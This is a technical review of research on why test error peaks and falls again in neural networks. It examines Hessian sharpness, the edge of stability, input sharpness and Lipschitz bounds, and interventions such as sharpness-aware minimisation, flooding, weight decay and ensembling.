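Stephenson and Lee and *Two Speeds of Learning* both report that a newly fitted final layer performs better than the one from ordinary training. Much of the peak in test error therefore seems to come from the final layer, which agrees with Heckel and Yilmaz's results for a convolutional network. The first two papers disagree about the features below that layer. If useful features arrive late, the features should improve during the second fall in error, but *Two Speeds of Learning* reports that they deteriorate and are then influenced by wrong labels. That account explains the rise in error better than the recovery, since it is unclear why updates dominated by wrong labels would improve test accuracy.

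The order of learning is another difficulty, because noise affects what Stephenson and Lee's linear model learns first, while Kubo's networks learn the wrong labels after the clean ones. These results could still be compatible, since noise in a linear model spreads over the weights rather than being confined to particular images. A network might learn a coarse feature early, distort it while memorising wrong labels, and pick up finer features later. Kubo and colleagues didn't measure features in a way that could test this. They argue that differences in learning speed can't by themselves explain good predictions from a network that has fitted wrong labels exactly.

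The learning-speed explanation has the best support from interventions, since changing the relative learning speeds of the layers removed the peak in two kinds of network. It doesn't identify the slow features in a deep network or explain why Kubo's middle-sized network failed to recover. Applying Heckel and Yilmaz's layer-wise step sizes to Kubo's three networks would help answer these questions, particularly if the experiment also measured feature quality.

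### How the curvature changes during a run

In the two-feature linear model, the training loss is quadratic, so its curvatures stay at 1 and 0.0225 throughout training. Three sharpness measures, the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the effective dimensionality, are therefore identical at steps 15, 75 and 670, while the test error rises from 3.23 to 3.83 and then falls to 3.06. The low-pass filter measure includes the training loss, so it falls at every step. Curvature determines how fast the model learns each feature, but measuring it during training would not reveal the peak in test error.

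A neural network's curvature changes during training, and the step size limits how far it can rise. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, so the weights get closer to the bottom only if λ is below 2/η. In a quadratic bowl with curvatures 100 and 1, a step size of 0.019 gives a factor of −0.9 along the steep direction, and the weights jump from side to side but get closer. A step size of 0.021 gives −1.1, and they get 10% further away with every step.

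*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which networks reached this limit under full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from all the training examples. In one, a small network was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 0.01, which set the limit at 200. The largest eigenvalue climbed to 200, a rise the paper calls progressive sharpening. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

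The loss kept falling, though unevenly, while the largest eigenvalue stayed at or just above 200, a regime called the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, training would have diverged. Cutting the step size to 2/300 made the eigenvalue climb again until it reached the new limit of 300. With steps too small for the limit to matter, the largest eigenvalue of one image network rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228. Networks sharpen less when they are wide or shallow, or when the task is easy.

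Cohen and colleagues don't know why gradient descent keeps increasing the sharpness, and they don't claim that it affects generalisation. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function with the same behaviour and proved why training on it ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.

### What the limit does to tracking

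In an invented example, a network trains by full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and its test error at five checkpoints is 50, 25, 32, 28 and 20%. Its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the training loss Hessian, might be 50, 200, 200, 200 and 120 there, a typical pattern under cross-entropy. Of the ten pairs of checkpoints, error and sharpness change in the same direction in three and in opposite directions in four, and sharpness is tied in the other three, so Kendall's coefficient is −0.1.

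Test error and sharpness disagree mostly at the start of the run, when learning lowers the error and raises the sharpness. The error then rises to a peak and begins to fall while the sharpness stays at its limit. At the end, sharpness drops along with the second fall in error, but only because the network's predictions grow more confident, which shrinks the curvature of the cross-entropy loss. With a squared-error loss, the sharpness would probably stay near 200 and the coefficient would be −0.4.

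The height of the plateau is also weak evidence about the network, because halving the step size would double it to 400 whether or not the test error changed. A learning-rate schedule causes a similar problem. Cutting the step size mid-run lets the eigenvalue rise again, and that rise could happen to coincide with the peak in test error.

The limit applies only to the largest eigenvalue. The trace and the smallest non-zero eigenvalue can keep changing after it levels off, so they might still follow the error. A network that has to memorise many wrong labels might also reach the limit later than Cohen's networks did, and its climb in sharpness could then overlap with the rise in error.

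### Adam and small batches

Most of the experiments on epoch-wise double descent used Adam, which changes the stability limit. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows that Adam without momentum (the carrying of part of the previous step into the next) is stable only if the largest eigenvalue of a rescaled Hessian stays below 2/η. The rescaling divides each weight's row of the Hessian by the size of its gradients. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) calls this eigenvalue the preconditioned sharpness.

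Momentum raises the limit. Cohen and colleagues prove that on a quadratic bowl, one common form of momentum with strength β has a limit of (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at the usual β of 0.9. Adam averages past gradients instead of adding them up, which makes its steps ten times smaller by comparison, so its limit is 38/η. With the step size of 0.0001 in *Two Speeds of Learning*, that is 380,000.

For a single weight, the ordinary curvature then has to stay below 380,000 times the typical gradient. A gradient of 0.001 allows a curvature of 380, and a gradient of 0.0001 allows only 38. Adam's limit on ordinary sharpness therefore rises and falls with the gradients. If memorising wrong labels temporarily makes the gradients larger, the ordinary sharpness could rise and fall with them, and would appear to track the test error even if curvature had no influence on it. Recording the preconditioned sharpness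 as well would help to distinguish this from a real effect of curvature.

With small random batches, the largest eigenvalue doesn't settle at any fixed value. Cohen and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that smaller batches and larger steps both keep it lower throughout training. Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, suggest that the trace is the better quantity to watch in this case. They cite a proof that if training converges with fresh label noise at every step, the trace ends up below a limit proportional to 1/η. Double-descent experiments fix their wrong labels once at the start, so the proof doesn't cover them directly. Wu and colleagues list a clear theory of large steps for Adam and stochastic gradient descent as an open problem.

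They also fitted a network with 1,000 hidden units to 30 noisy points on a curve, using step sizes between 0.01 and 0.5. Larger steps gave simpler functions, made of fewer straight pieces. The step size can therefore affect both sharpness and overfitting, so sharpness might predict which of several runs will overfit even if it doesn't track the error within a single run.

### The missing measurement

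No published study seems to have measured the Hessian along a training run that shows epoch-wise double descent. The closest is *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), which found double descent over epochs in the input sharpness of convolutional networks. The 2026 experiments by Kubo's group and in *Two Speeds of Learning* tracked runs with epoch-wise double descent but didn't measure curvature.

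The form of the cross-entropy loss suggests how sharpness might change during training. The factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability given to a class, sums to 0.9 over ten classes at the start. It falls towards zero as the network grows confident about its labels, including the wrong ones, while the gradients of the outputs grow. Their product could easily rise and then fall, peaking while the network is memorising. Whether that peak would coincide with the peak in test error is much harder to guess, because it depends on whether the factor or the gradients change faster.

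*Two Speeds of Learning* used 200 checkpoints from each run. Finding the largest Hessian eigenvalue at each one with 20 rounds of power iteration on 5,000 training images would take 4,000 Hessian-vector products. If each product takes about as much compute as three gradients, the total is equivalent to about 1,200 epochs of training, or less than a third of the original run. The same run with clean labels would show how much sharpness changes when the error has no peak. A run with Heckel and Yilmaz's layer-wise step sizes would be a better control, because it keeps the wrong labels but removes the peak. If sharpness still rose and fell in that run, it would be tracking the memorisation of labels and not the test error.

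## Sharpness of the loss with respect to the input

Rescaling a network's layers can change its Hessian without changing its predictions. Some researchers therefore hold the weights fixed and measure how fast the loss changes when the input moves slightly. This input sharpness depends only on the function the network computes, so such rescaling can't affect it. It also makes networks of different widths easier to compare, because the input has the same number of dimensions at every width. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), whether the network has 500 weights or 11 million.

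*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the gradient of an image classifier's outputs with respect to its input can predict generalisation in many settings. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, by Gamba, Englesson, Björkman and Azizpour, applies this idea to double descent across a range of network widths and training times.

### Slopes, curvature and paths

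The loss on one training image is a function of the image's 3,072 pixel values. The length of this function's gradient is its slope in the steepest direction. If the length is 0.2, moving the image a distance of 0.01 changes the loss by at most about 0.002. The first measure of sharpness is the average of this length over the training images.

The second measure is curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the image moves. A full Hessian with respect to the pixels would have about 9.4 million entries per image, and most directions in pixel space only add static to a photograph. The researchers therefore keep to realistic changes. They make four copies of each image with slightly different brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, move the image a tenth of the way towards each copy, and compute the gradient g there. Up to a constant, the curvature is the average over images of

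√( Σ ‖g(x) − g(x + 0.1u)‖² )

where x is the image, u is the change that leads to one of the copies, and the sum runs over the four copies.

Both measures describe the loss right at a training image. A network can be flat there and steep a short distance away, so the measures are also averaged along paths that start at the image. Each colour of an image is a 32 × 32 table of numbers, which a standard method (singular value decomposition) splits into 32 simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. Removing one of the weakest patterns barely alters the picture. A path runs in straight lines from the original image through copies with more and more of these patterns missing, up to seven. The final figure is an average along each path, over several paths per image, and over the whole training set. The method doesn't search for the worst direction, so the result is little evidence of how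 the network handles images altered on purpose to fool it.

Input sharpness still depends on the network's confidence. Under cross-entropy, a network can look smoother just because it has become more confident in its training labels, which also flattens the Hessian.

### Results over width and training time

The main experiments used convolutional networks with four stages of w, 2w, 4w and 8w filters, for every base width w from 1 to 64. The networks trained for 4,000 epochs with three random seeds, on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise and on CIFAR-100 without added noise. The experiments used no weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or data augmentation, so that any smoothness would have to come from the network and the training algorithm.

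On CIFAR-10 the interpolation threshold was at width 15, where the network has about 87,000 weights, less than twice the number of training images. The rule for squared error would put the threshold at 500,000 weights. The measured threshold is much closer to Greydanus's observation that, with cross-entropy, the peak comes at about one weight per example.

The gradient length and the curvature peaked at the threshold, as the test error did, and then fell quickly as the networks widened. This held at the training images and along paths of every length. Past the threshold, the loss at the training images was close to zero, but the loss along the paths still had a peak, because networks that could only just fit an image did much worse on slightly altered copies. CIFAR-100 gave the same pattern, as did a translation task in which the researchers varied the size of transformers and measured only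 the gradient length.

They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet18s, using the Adam optimiser and random shifts and mirror images. The threshold moved to width 18, and the measures again rose and fell. Test error peaked at a width slightly below the threshold, which they attributed to the coarse steps in network size. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether these ResNets used batch normalisation.

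They then measured sharpness separately for correctly and wrongly labelled training images, and it peaked higher around the wrongly labelled ones. The more surprising result came beyond the peak, where the wide networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a large region around each mislabelled image. This differs from a common picture of harmless overfitting, based on fitting polynomials, in which the curve follows the true trend except for a narrow spike at each wrong point, so few new inputs land on a spike.

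The researchers argue that test error falls in wide networks, even though these networks spread wrong labels to nearby inputs, because they spread the correct labels too, and 80% of the labels are correct. Networks at the threshold fit even the correctly labelled images in a jagged way, so they lose accuracy everywhere, while wide networks lose it mainly near the mislabelled images.

Networks of width 15 or more showed double descent over training time in both test error and gradient length. In narrower networks, test error didn't fall a second time, and gradient length didn't come down either. The comparison rests on colour maps drawn from 72 checkpoints per network. The maps show similar shapes but don't measure how closely the two quantities agree, as a rank correlation would.

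### Smooth networks that predict badly

If smoothness helps by extending labels to nearby images, it should help only where the labels are correct. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* tests this in two ways.

The first experiment used wrong labels for 80% of the training images in 20 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes, chosen at random. Each class has 500 training images, so 8,000 labels were wrong, or 16% of the training set. (The paper gives 20%, which is the share of images that belong to the affected classes.) As the networks widened past the threshold, the loss became smoother around both correctly and wrongly labelled images. Test error still showed double descent on the 80 untouched classes, but the second fall disappeared on the 20 corrupted ones. A smoother network extends each training label to nearby images, and most of the labels in the corrupted classes were wrong.

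The second experiment used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with every label corrupted. Sharpness along the paths still peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell as the networks widened, but test performance stayed close to chance at every width.

Input sharpness peaks where networks begin to fit the training set, but its fall beyond the peak looks much the same whether or not there was anything to learn. The shape of its curve therefore can't show whether test error will fall a second time, which seriously limits its use as a predictor. The Hessian in linear regression has a similar limitation because it doesn't depend on the labels at all. Input sharpness does depend on them, and its peaks are higher around examples with wrong labels.

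The paper doesn't report test loss for this experiment. The random-label networks may have had a peak in test loss like the one Cheng and Spiegel found, in which case input sharpness would still have tracked test loss while test error stayed level.

### Measuring the outputs instead of the loss

One way to remove the effect of confidence is to leave out the loss and measure how fast the network's outputs change with the input, as Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) did in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 5, moving an image by 0.1 moves the outputs by at most 0.5.

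Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is computationally intractable, so they computed a lower and an upper bound. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small region around each image, so it acts there as a matrix. For the lower bound, they used power iteration to find the largest factor by which that matrix stretches any change to the image, then took the root mean square of this factor over the training images. The upper bound is the product of the largest stretch factors of the separate layers. Rescaling the layers leaves both bounds unchanged.

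Both numbers peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell in convolutional networks and ResNet18s. The lower number did the same in vision transformers. The threshold was at width 14 for the convolutional networks and width 5 for the ResNets. It was at width 18 in the earlier ResNet experiment, which used a different optimiser and data augmentation, which Nakkiran and colleagues had found to move the threshold to wider networks.

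The lower number followed the same curve on test images and images of random noise as on the training images, including the fall past the threshold, and its values on noise were close to those on the training set. The distance each layer's weights had moved from their starting values, relative to the size of those values, also peaked at the threshold in every layer of the convolutional networks and most layers of the ResNets. He and colleagues found a less regular pattern in pruned networks, where this distance had no clear peak on CIFAR-100.

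Gamba and colleagues also measured confidence directly and found that it rose steadily with width, so it can't account for a peak. Since the Lipschitz constant contains no confidence factor and still falls beyond the threshold, wider networks do compute smoother functions.

During training, by contrast, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant never fell at any width. In narrow networks it rose and soon levelled off. Near the threshold it kept climbing as the network slowly fitted the wrong labels, and test error climbed with it. Wide networks fitted the data quickly, and the bound then rose slowly. Gamba and colleagues found that its rate of growth, not its value, followed the rise and fall of test error.

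The slope of the loss is a confidence factor times the slope of the outputs. If the slope of the outputs never falls, the late fall in the slope of the loss in the earlier epoch-wise result must come from growing confidence. This inference combines experiments with different learning rates and training lengths, but it suggests that the second fall in test error over epochs happens without the function becoming smoother around the training images. A falling growth rate is also weak evidence of smoothing, because almost any quantity grows more slowly once the training loss is near zero and the weights barely move.

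A 2021 theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which Gamba and colleagues cite, gives some reason to expect the peak over width. It shows that, for a broad class of models, fitting the data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. A network with barely enough weights to fit noisy data would then have to be rough.

*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (Miñoza, Legara and Monterola, 2026) gives a more specific account for a single layer whose output is a smoothed maximum of linear functions, one per neuron. The output curves most where two neurons tie for the maximum. With one neuron per training point, these ties occur at every boundary between neighbouring points. With k neurons per point, neighbouring neurons have more similar weights, and the upper bound on the curvature shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/d), where d is the number of input dimensions.

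For images with d = 3,072, a thousand times as many neurons would lower the bound by less than 0.5%. The bound would fall faster if d were the much smaller number of directions in which real images vary, but the proof places the neurons by hand on an even grid and doesn't cover trained networks. It also doesn't cover layers with fewer neurons than training points, so it gives a falling curve but not a peak.

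### From flat weights to smooth functions

The two kinds of sharpness would agree if flat minima forced a network to be smooth in its input. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying (2021) derived an inequality linking flatness to input smoothness from the fact that a network's first layer multiplies the input by its weights.

Take a network with one output f, and let W₁ be the weights of its first layer. The rest of the network depends on the input x only through the product W₁x. Let a be the gradient of f with respect to that product. The gradient with respect to the first-layer weights then has length ‖a‖ × ‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most ‖W₁‖ × ‖a‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch an input. Both contain ‖a‖, so

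‖gradient with respect to x‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) × ‖gradient with respect to W₁‖

With squared error and an exact fit, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared length of the gradient with respect to all the weights. That is at least as large as the part belonging to the first layer, which gives

average of ‖gradient with respect to x‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × trace

If the first-layer weights are not too large and the inputs not too small, a low Hessian trace guarantees that the network's outputs change slowly around the training examples. Ma and Ying tested this on a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Across solutions found with different learning rates and batch sizes, the gradients with respect to the weights and the inputs were strongly correlated, and large learning rates with small batches tended to make both small.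 Each comparison kept the network's size fixed, so the experiments don't show what happens as width varies.

The factor in front of the trace can make the inequality loose. For a network that outputs uvx, with first-layer weight u and a single training input x = 1, the left-hand side is (uv)² and the right-hand side is u²(u² + v²). The weights (u, v) = (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) give the same function and the same trace, 100.01. The left-hand side is 1 for both, but the right-hand side is 10,001 for the first pair and 1.0001 for the second.

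In linear regression the factor does all the work. The gradient of a linear prediction with respect to its features is just the list of weights, so its squared length is the squared norm of the solution. With 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and true weights whose squares add up to 1, the averages are approximately:

| Features | Hessian trace | Squared input gradient | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
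| 50 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 90 | 11 | 10 |
| 110 | 110 | 12 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 0.2 | 1.01 |

Around the threshold, the input gradient rises and falls with the error, while the trace keeps increasing. The inequality still holds because its factor contains the squared norm of the weights, and the trace cancels against the squared length of the inputs. Input sharpness can therefore follow double descent when parameter sharpness doesn't, even though a valid bound links them.

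Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, found the same weakness in trained networks. They extended the inequality to networks with several outputs and replaced the smallest input in the factor with an average over inputs, which makes the bound more stable. They also bounded a related quantity, the ratio by which the network shrinks a tiny cube of inputs. They trained 100 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset, varying the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. In some cases the input sensitivity and its bound were negatively correlated, even though the sensitivity still rose with the trace. They attribute this to the factor containing the first-layer weights. When they summed the sensitivities to every layer's input and used every layer's weights in the bound, the correlation was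 positive in every case.

Correcting for scale also matters when networks differ in architecture. Among 181 pretrained vision transformers, Chen and colleagues found that models with lower adaptive sharpness generally had lower sensitivity, normalised by the size of the input. Some families of models were clear exceptions, and the relationship did not appear without the corrections for scale.

With cross-entropy, the link between sharpness in the weights and sharpness in the input is even weaker, because the trace equals the average squared gradient only for squared error. As confidence grows, the two can move in opposite directions. A network like those at the peak in the experiments of Singh's group could be almost perfectly flat in its weights and still steep in its input. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by training their own networks with squared error and switching to it when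 they measured the sharpness of the pretrained transformers.

Gamba and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and found that the two kinds of sharpness agreed. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian peaked at the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, as did the input gradient. Like Bisla's experiment, theirs varied network width, but it used different training and included convolutional networks as well as ResNets. It also included CIFAR-100, apparently without added label noise, so a peak in curvature may not require wrong labels. The convolutional networks trained for only 500 epochs, and those near the threshold had only just fitted their data, so their Hessian might still have collapsed with more training, as it did in the much longer runs of Singh's group.

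They also report that the smallest non-zero eigenvalue peaked at the threshold, whereas in linear regression it falls to zero there. This result is uncertain because they explain how they estimated the largest eigenvalue but not the smallest non-zero one, which is very hard to separate from the many near-zero eigenvalues in a network with up to 11 million weights.

To explain the agreement, they prove a version of the inequality for the gradient of the loss. Its right-hand side is the trace multiplied by twice the largest loss on any training example, plus a small remainder. The proof assumes squared error, which the experiments don't use. When a network fits its training data exactly, the largest loss is zero, so both sides vanish however sharp the minimum is. The theorem therefore can't explain why curvature differs between two networks that both fit their data perfectly.

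Even if the two kinds of sharpness were tightly linked, a further argument would be needed to connect smoothness to test error. Ma and Ying make that connection by assuming that most new examples lie close to some training example, so a smooth function can't be far wrong on them. Chen and colleagues object that this would require a huge amount of training data. In their own experiments, sharpness was always more closely correlated with the sensitivity measures than with the generalisation gap. They conclude that flatness by itself makes a network robust to small changes in its input, but that better generalisation requires other conditions as well. They give the example of a language model that has to find one fact in a long text. A small change in the question should change the answer completely, so a model that is too smooth would fail.

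## Whether flatter solutions cause the second fall in error

Sharpness and test error rise and fall together in several of the width sweeps, but both could be responding to something else, such as how far each network has fitted its wrong labels. To test whether flatness is the cause, researchers have to intervene. If flatness causes the second fall, training that favours flat solutions should lower the peak or make the fall start sooner. If a method removes the peak without lowering the curvature, it can't be working through flatness.

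### Training that favours flat solutions

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and three co-workers introduced in 2020, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low training loss. It tries to minimise

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

where w is the list of weights and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Finding the worst ε exactly would be slow, so SAM estimates it. At each step, it moves a distance ρ uphill along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and applies that second gradient to the original weights.

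In a network with two weights that outputs uvx, SAM can reach a flatter solution than gradient descent. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², and the trace of its Hessian is 100.01 at (10, 0.1) but only 2 at (1, 1). Gradient descent with tiny steps keeps u² − v² constant, so a run that starts at (10, 0.11) stays near the sharp minimum. The gradient at the start is (0.011, 1). SAM with ρ = 0.1 uses (0.23, 11) instead, which shrinks u² − v², and repeated steps move the weights along the valley towards (1, 1). In linear regression, SAM can't find a flatter solution because the Hessian is the same at every solution.

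Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization*, came closest to testing SAM across a double-descent sweep. They trained ResNet18s with 4 to 256 filters on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. With label noise, networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent tended to overfit as they grew, but those trained with SAM did not. At the highest noise level, SAM's advantage in accuracy grew with network size from 5% to nearly 50%.

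This result fits the idea that flatness helps large networks, but we can learn little from it about the peak. The paper doesn't discuss one, and the width doubles from each network to the next, so the sweep could easily miss a narrow peak. SAM's advantage also stopped growing with network size without weight decay. Most double-descent sweeps use no weight decay, so the benefit might not appear in them.

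Shin and colleagues suggest that SAM needs both flat and sharp solutions to select from, and that only large networks have both. When they fitted a curve with one-hidden-layer networks, SAM and ordinary training found much the same function with 5 or 10 hidden units, but SAM found a simpler one with 100 or 1,000. Nakkiran's group proposed in 2019 that there is effectively only one way to fit the data at the interpolation threshold, where the error is highest. If so, SAM has little to select from there, and a failure to lower the peak would be weak evidence against flatness as the cause of the second fall in error.

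### Why SAM helps with wrong labels

SAM's advantage when some training labels are wrong may have little to do with flatness. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, point out that its test accuracy on noisy data peaks early in training, long before the loss converges. On CIFAR-10 with 30% label noise, SAM's best accuracy was 17% higher than that of ordinary training. The sharpness of the final solution can't explain an advantage that appears earlier.

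They split each example's gradient into two factors: how wrong the network's prediction is, and how the network's output responds to its weights. In a linear classifier, SAM can change only the first factor. Let z be the score for the example's label, positive if the classifier agrees with the label. SAM multiplies the example's gradient by

(1 + e^z) / (1 + e^(z − C))

where C is ρ times the length of the input. With C = 1, an example with z = 3 counts 2.5 times as much as before, and one with z = −2 counts only 1.08 times as much. Early in training the correctly labelled examples are mostly the ones with high scores, so they keep steering the classifier for longer, and it memorises the wrong labels later.

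The same reweighting occurs in deep networks but matters little. Baek and colleagues found that applying SAM only to the first factor barely improved on ordinary training, while applying it only to the second kept nearly all of SAM's benefit. They proved that, for a two-layer linear network, this second version is approximately ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights and inputs. Adding such penalties to ordinary training of deep networks recovered much of SAM's benefit.

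That fits the epoch-wise results, where much of the peak seemed to come from the final layer. Other work also explains SAM without relying on the flatness of the final solution. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) argues that SAM slows the memorisation of wrong labels by weakening particular components of the gradient. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026), SAM first shrinks the first layer's weights and then lines them up with the right answer, much as training with fresh label noise at every step does.

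Slower memorisation also complicates any comparison of error curves. A network that takes longer to fit wrong labels has a lower effective model complexity after the same number of epochs, so SAM probably moves the interpolation threshold to wider networks. If a SAM sweep shows no peak, the peak may just have moved beyond the widths tested.

### Holding the training loss above a floor

Flooding, a method from Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, stops the training loss from reaching zero. It replaces the loss L with

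|L − b| + b

where b is a small positive number called the flood level. While L is above b, training goes downhill as usual. Once L drops below b, the sign of the gradient flips and training goes uphill, so the loss hovers around b.

Ishida and colleagues expected the weights to wander at this level until they drifted into a flat region. This is plausible because when a downhill step is followed by an uphill step on the same data, the two nearly cancel, leaving a move of about −η²Hg, where η is the step size, H the Hessian and g the gradient. That is a downhill step on ½‖g‖², so flooding tends to move the weights towards places where the loss has a gentle slope. SAM has a similar effect because, for small ρ, it approximately minimises the loss plus ρ‖g‖.

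In most of the flooding experiments, test loss fell, rose and fell again, sometimes within about 100 epochs. The datasets had no added label noise. Test loss plotted along a line through the weights also became lower and flatter between the first time the training loss dipped below the floor and the end of training. Because flooding holds the training loss roughly constant over that period, a steadily falling training loss can't explain the flattening, as it could in many other measurements with cross-entropy.

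Still, flooding changes more than flatness. With b = 0.05, it keeps the typical probability that the network gives the right label at about 0.95. This lower confidence reduces the test loss without correcting any mistakes. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, flooding left accuracy almost unchanged, at 75.31% compared with 75.38%. With augmentation and a decaying learning rate, accuracy rose from 88.05% to 89.61%. The gains were larger on small artificial datasets with 10% of the labels flipped, where accuracy on one of them rose from 78.4% to 83.6%. The evidence for flatness is also weak, because a curve along one line through the weights shows little of a surface with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The flooding results show that flattening can accompany a second fall in test loss, but not which of flooding's effects causes the fall.

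### Weight decay removes the peak

Weight decay can remove the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues proved this for linear regression with Gaussian features in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020). With the best penalty for each problem, more data never raises the expected error, and a larger model doesn't either if its features are random projections of a fixed set of inputs.

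The formula for the error shows why. Take a direction in which X′X has the eigenvalue λ. In ordinary least squares, the noise adds s/λ to the excess error, which explodes as λ approaches zero. Adding the penalty c‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors changes the noise part to

sλ / (λ + c)²

which can never exceed s/(4c). The penalty keeps the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that least squares has to invert at c or above. In return it pulls the weights towards zero, which adds a bias of ‖β‖²c²/(p(λ + c)²) in each direction. The best compromise is c = ps/‖β‖², and then each direction adds s/(λ + c) in total.

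For n = 100 examples, noise variance s = 1 and ‖β‖² = 1, the excess error is approximately:

| Features p | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | infinite | 0.62 |
| 110 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 1000 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

With the best penalty, the error has no peak. It still rises slowly with the number of features, p, because each new feature adds another true weight to estimate.

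The penalty increases the curvature of the loss being minimised, which is the opposite of what the flatness idea would suggest. The Hessian of the training loss depends only on the inputs, so the penalty leaves it unchanged, but the Hessian of the penalised loss has c/n added to every eigenvalue. At p = 100, this raises the trace from 100 to 200, the largest eigenvalue from 4 to 5, and the smallest from about 0 to about 1. The penalty removes the peak because it adds curvature in the flattest direction.

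They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 for a million steps. With little or no weight decay, test error showed double descent even without added label noise. With the best weight decay for each width, test error mostly fell as width increased. The best weight decay was not the same for every width, so removing the peak this way requires held-out data to choose it.

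This experiment doesn't show how weight decay works in deep networks, because the paper reports errors but not sharpness. Weight decay limits how confident a classifier can become, which would stop the curvature of cross-entropy from vanishing. In small networks like those of Singh's group, where the loss surface was almost flat at the peak, removing the peak with weight decay might again raise the curvature.

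The theory also has exceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with two features, one much noisier than the other, in which even the best penalty gives a slightly higher error with two examples than with one.

### Averaging many networks

Cheng and Spiegel, whose Bayesian average of many networks showed no pronounced peak, prove that a single network's test loss, beyond the lowest loss any model could reach, is at most the sum of four terms:

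- approximation and shift, the difference between the network's excess loss on the real data and its excess loss on data generated by the best network of its size;
- batch regret, the loss that even the best predictor must pay in the worst case for not knowing the right weights;
- prior cost, the extra worst-case loss from averaging with a particular prior instead of the best one;
- the gap between the single best-fitting network and the Bayesian average, again in the worst case.

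Batch regret can't decrease as a family of networks expands to include more functions, so one of the other terms must cause the second fall in error.

Completely random labels help isolate the last term. A network whose final layer is all zeros gives every class the same probability, which is the right answer for random labels, so the approximation-and-shift term is zero. The single networks' loss at the peak was nearly four times that of the Bayesian average, so Cheng and Spiegel conclude that the gap between single networks and the average contributes a lot to the peak. They don't estimate the other terms for neural networks, and their average comes from eight runs of an approximate sampler, so the split between the terms remains uncertain.

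Averaging ordinary networks also works if there are enough of them. With 20% label noise, averaging the predicted probabilities of 32 or more separately trained networks removed the peak in test error. With random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in test loss but did not remove it. This is the cleanest intervention for the question of flatness because averaging predictions doesn't change the sharpness of any individual network. The peak must therefore come largely from differences between networks that fit the same data, which is consistent with the earlier finding that disagreement between networks rises and falls with test error.

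Bayesian averaging may offer some support for the flatness explanation, because a flat region contains more settings of the weights that fit the data than a narrow one and so counts for more in the average. But linear regression shows that averaging can also help for another reason. Averaging all linear models with a suitable Gaussian prior gives exactly the same predictions as the best weight decay in the table above. Both methods prevent the noise from moving the weights far along nearly flat directions.

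### Does flatness help in general?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two versions of the claim that flatness helps. The strong version is that sharpness correlates highly with test error. The weak version is that the flattest models do well, even if some sharp ones do too. They found no support for either version in several cases, including a set of 56 vision transformers.

They also tested 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. The flatter versions did worse on altered test images, such as sketches. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, the correlation between sharpness and test error never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where their error ranged from about 45% to 95%.

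The learning rate explains part of this pattern. Larger learning rates led to lower sharpness in most of the comparisons. A large learning rate often helps when a ResNet is trained from random weights, but during fine-tuning it can destroy a pretrained model's useful features and hurt performance on unfamiliar images. Sharpness can therefore reflect the learning rate in both cases, and its correlation with test error changes sign because the effect of the learning rate does.

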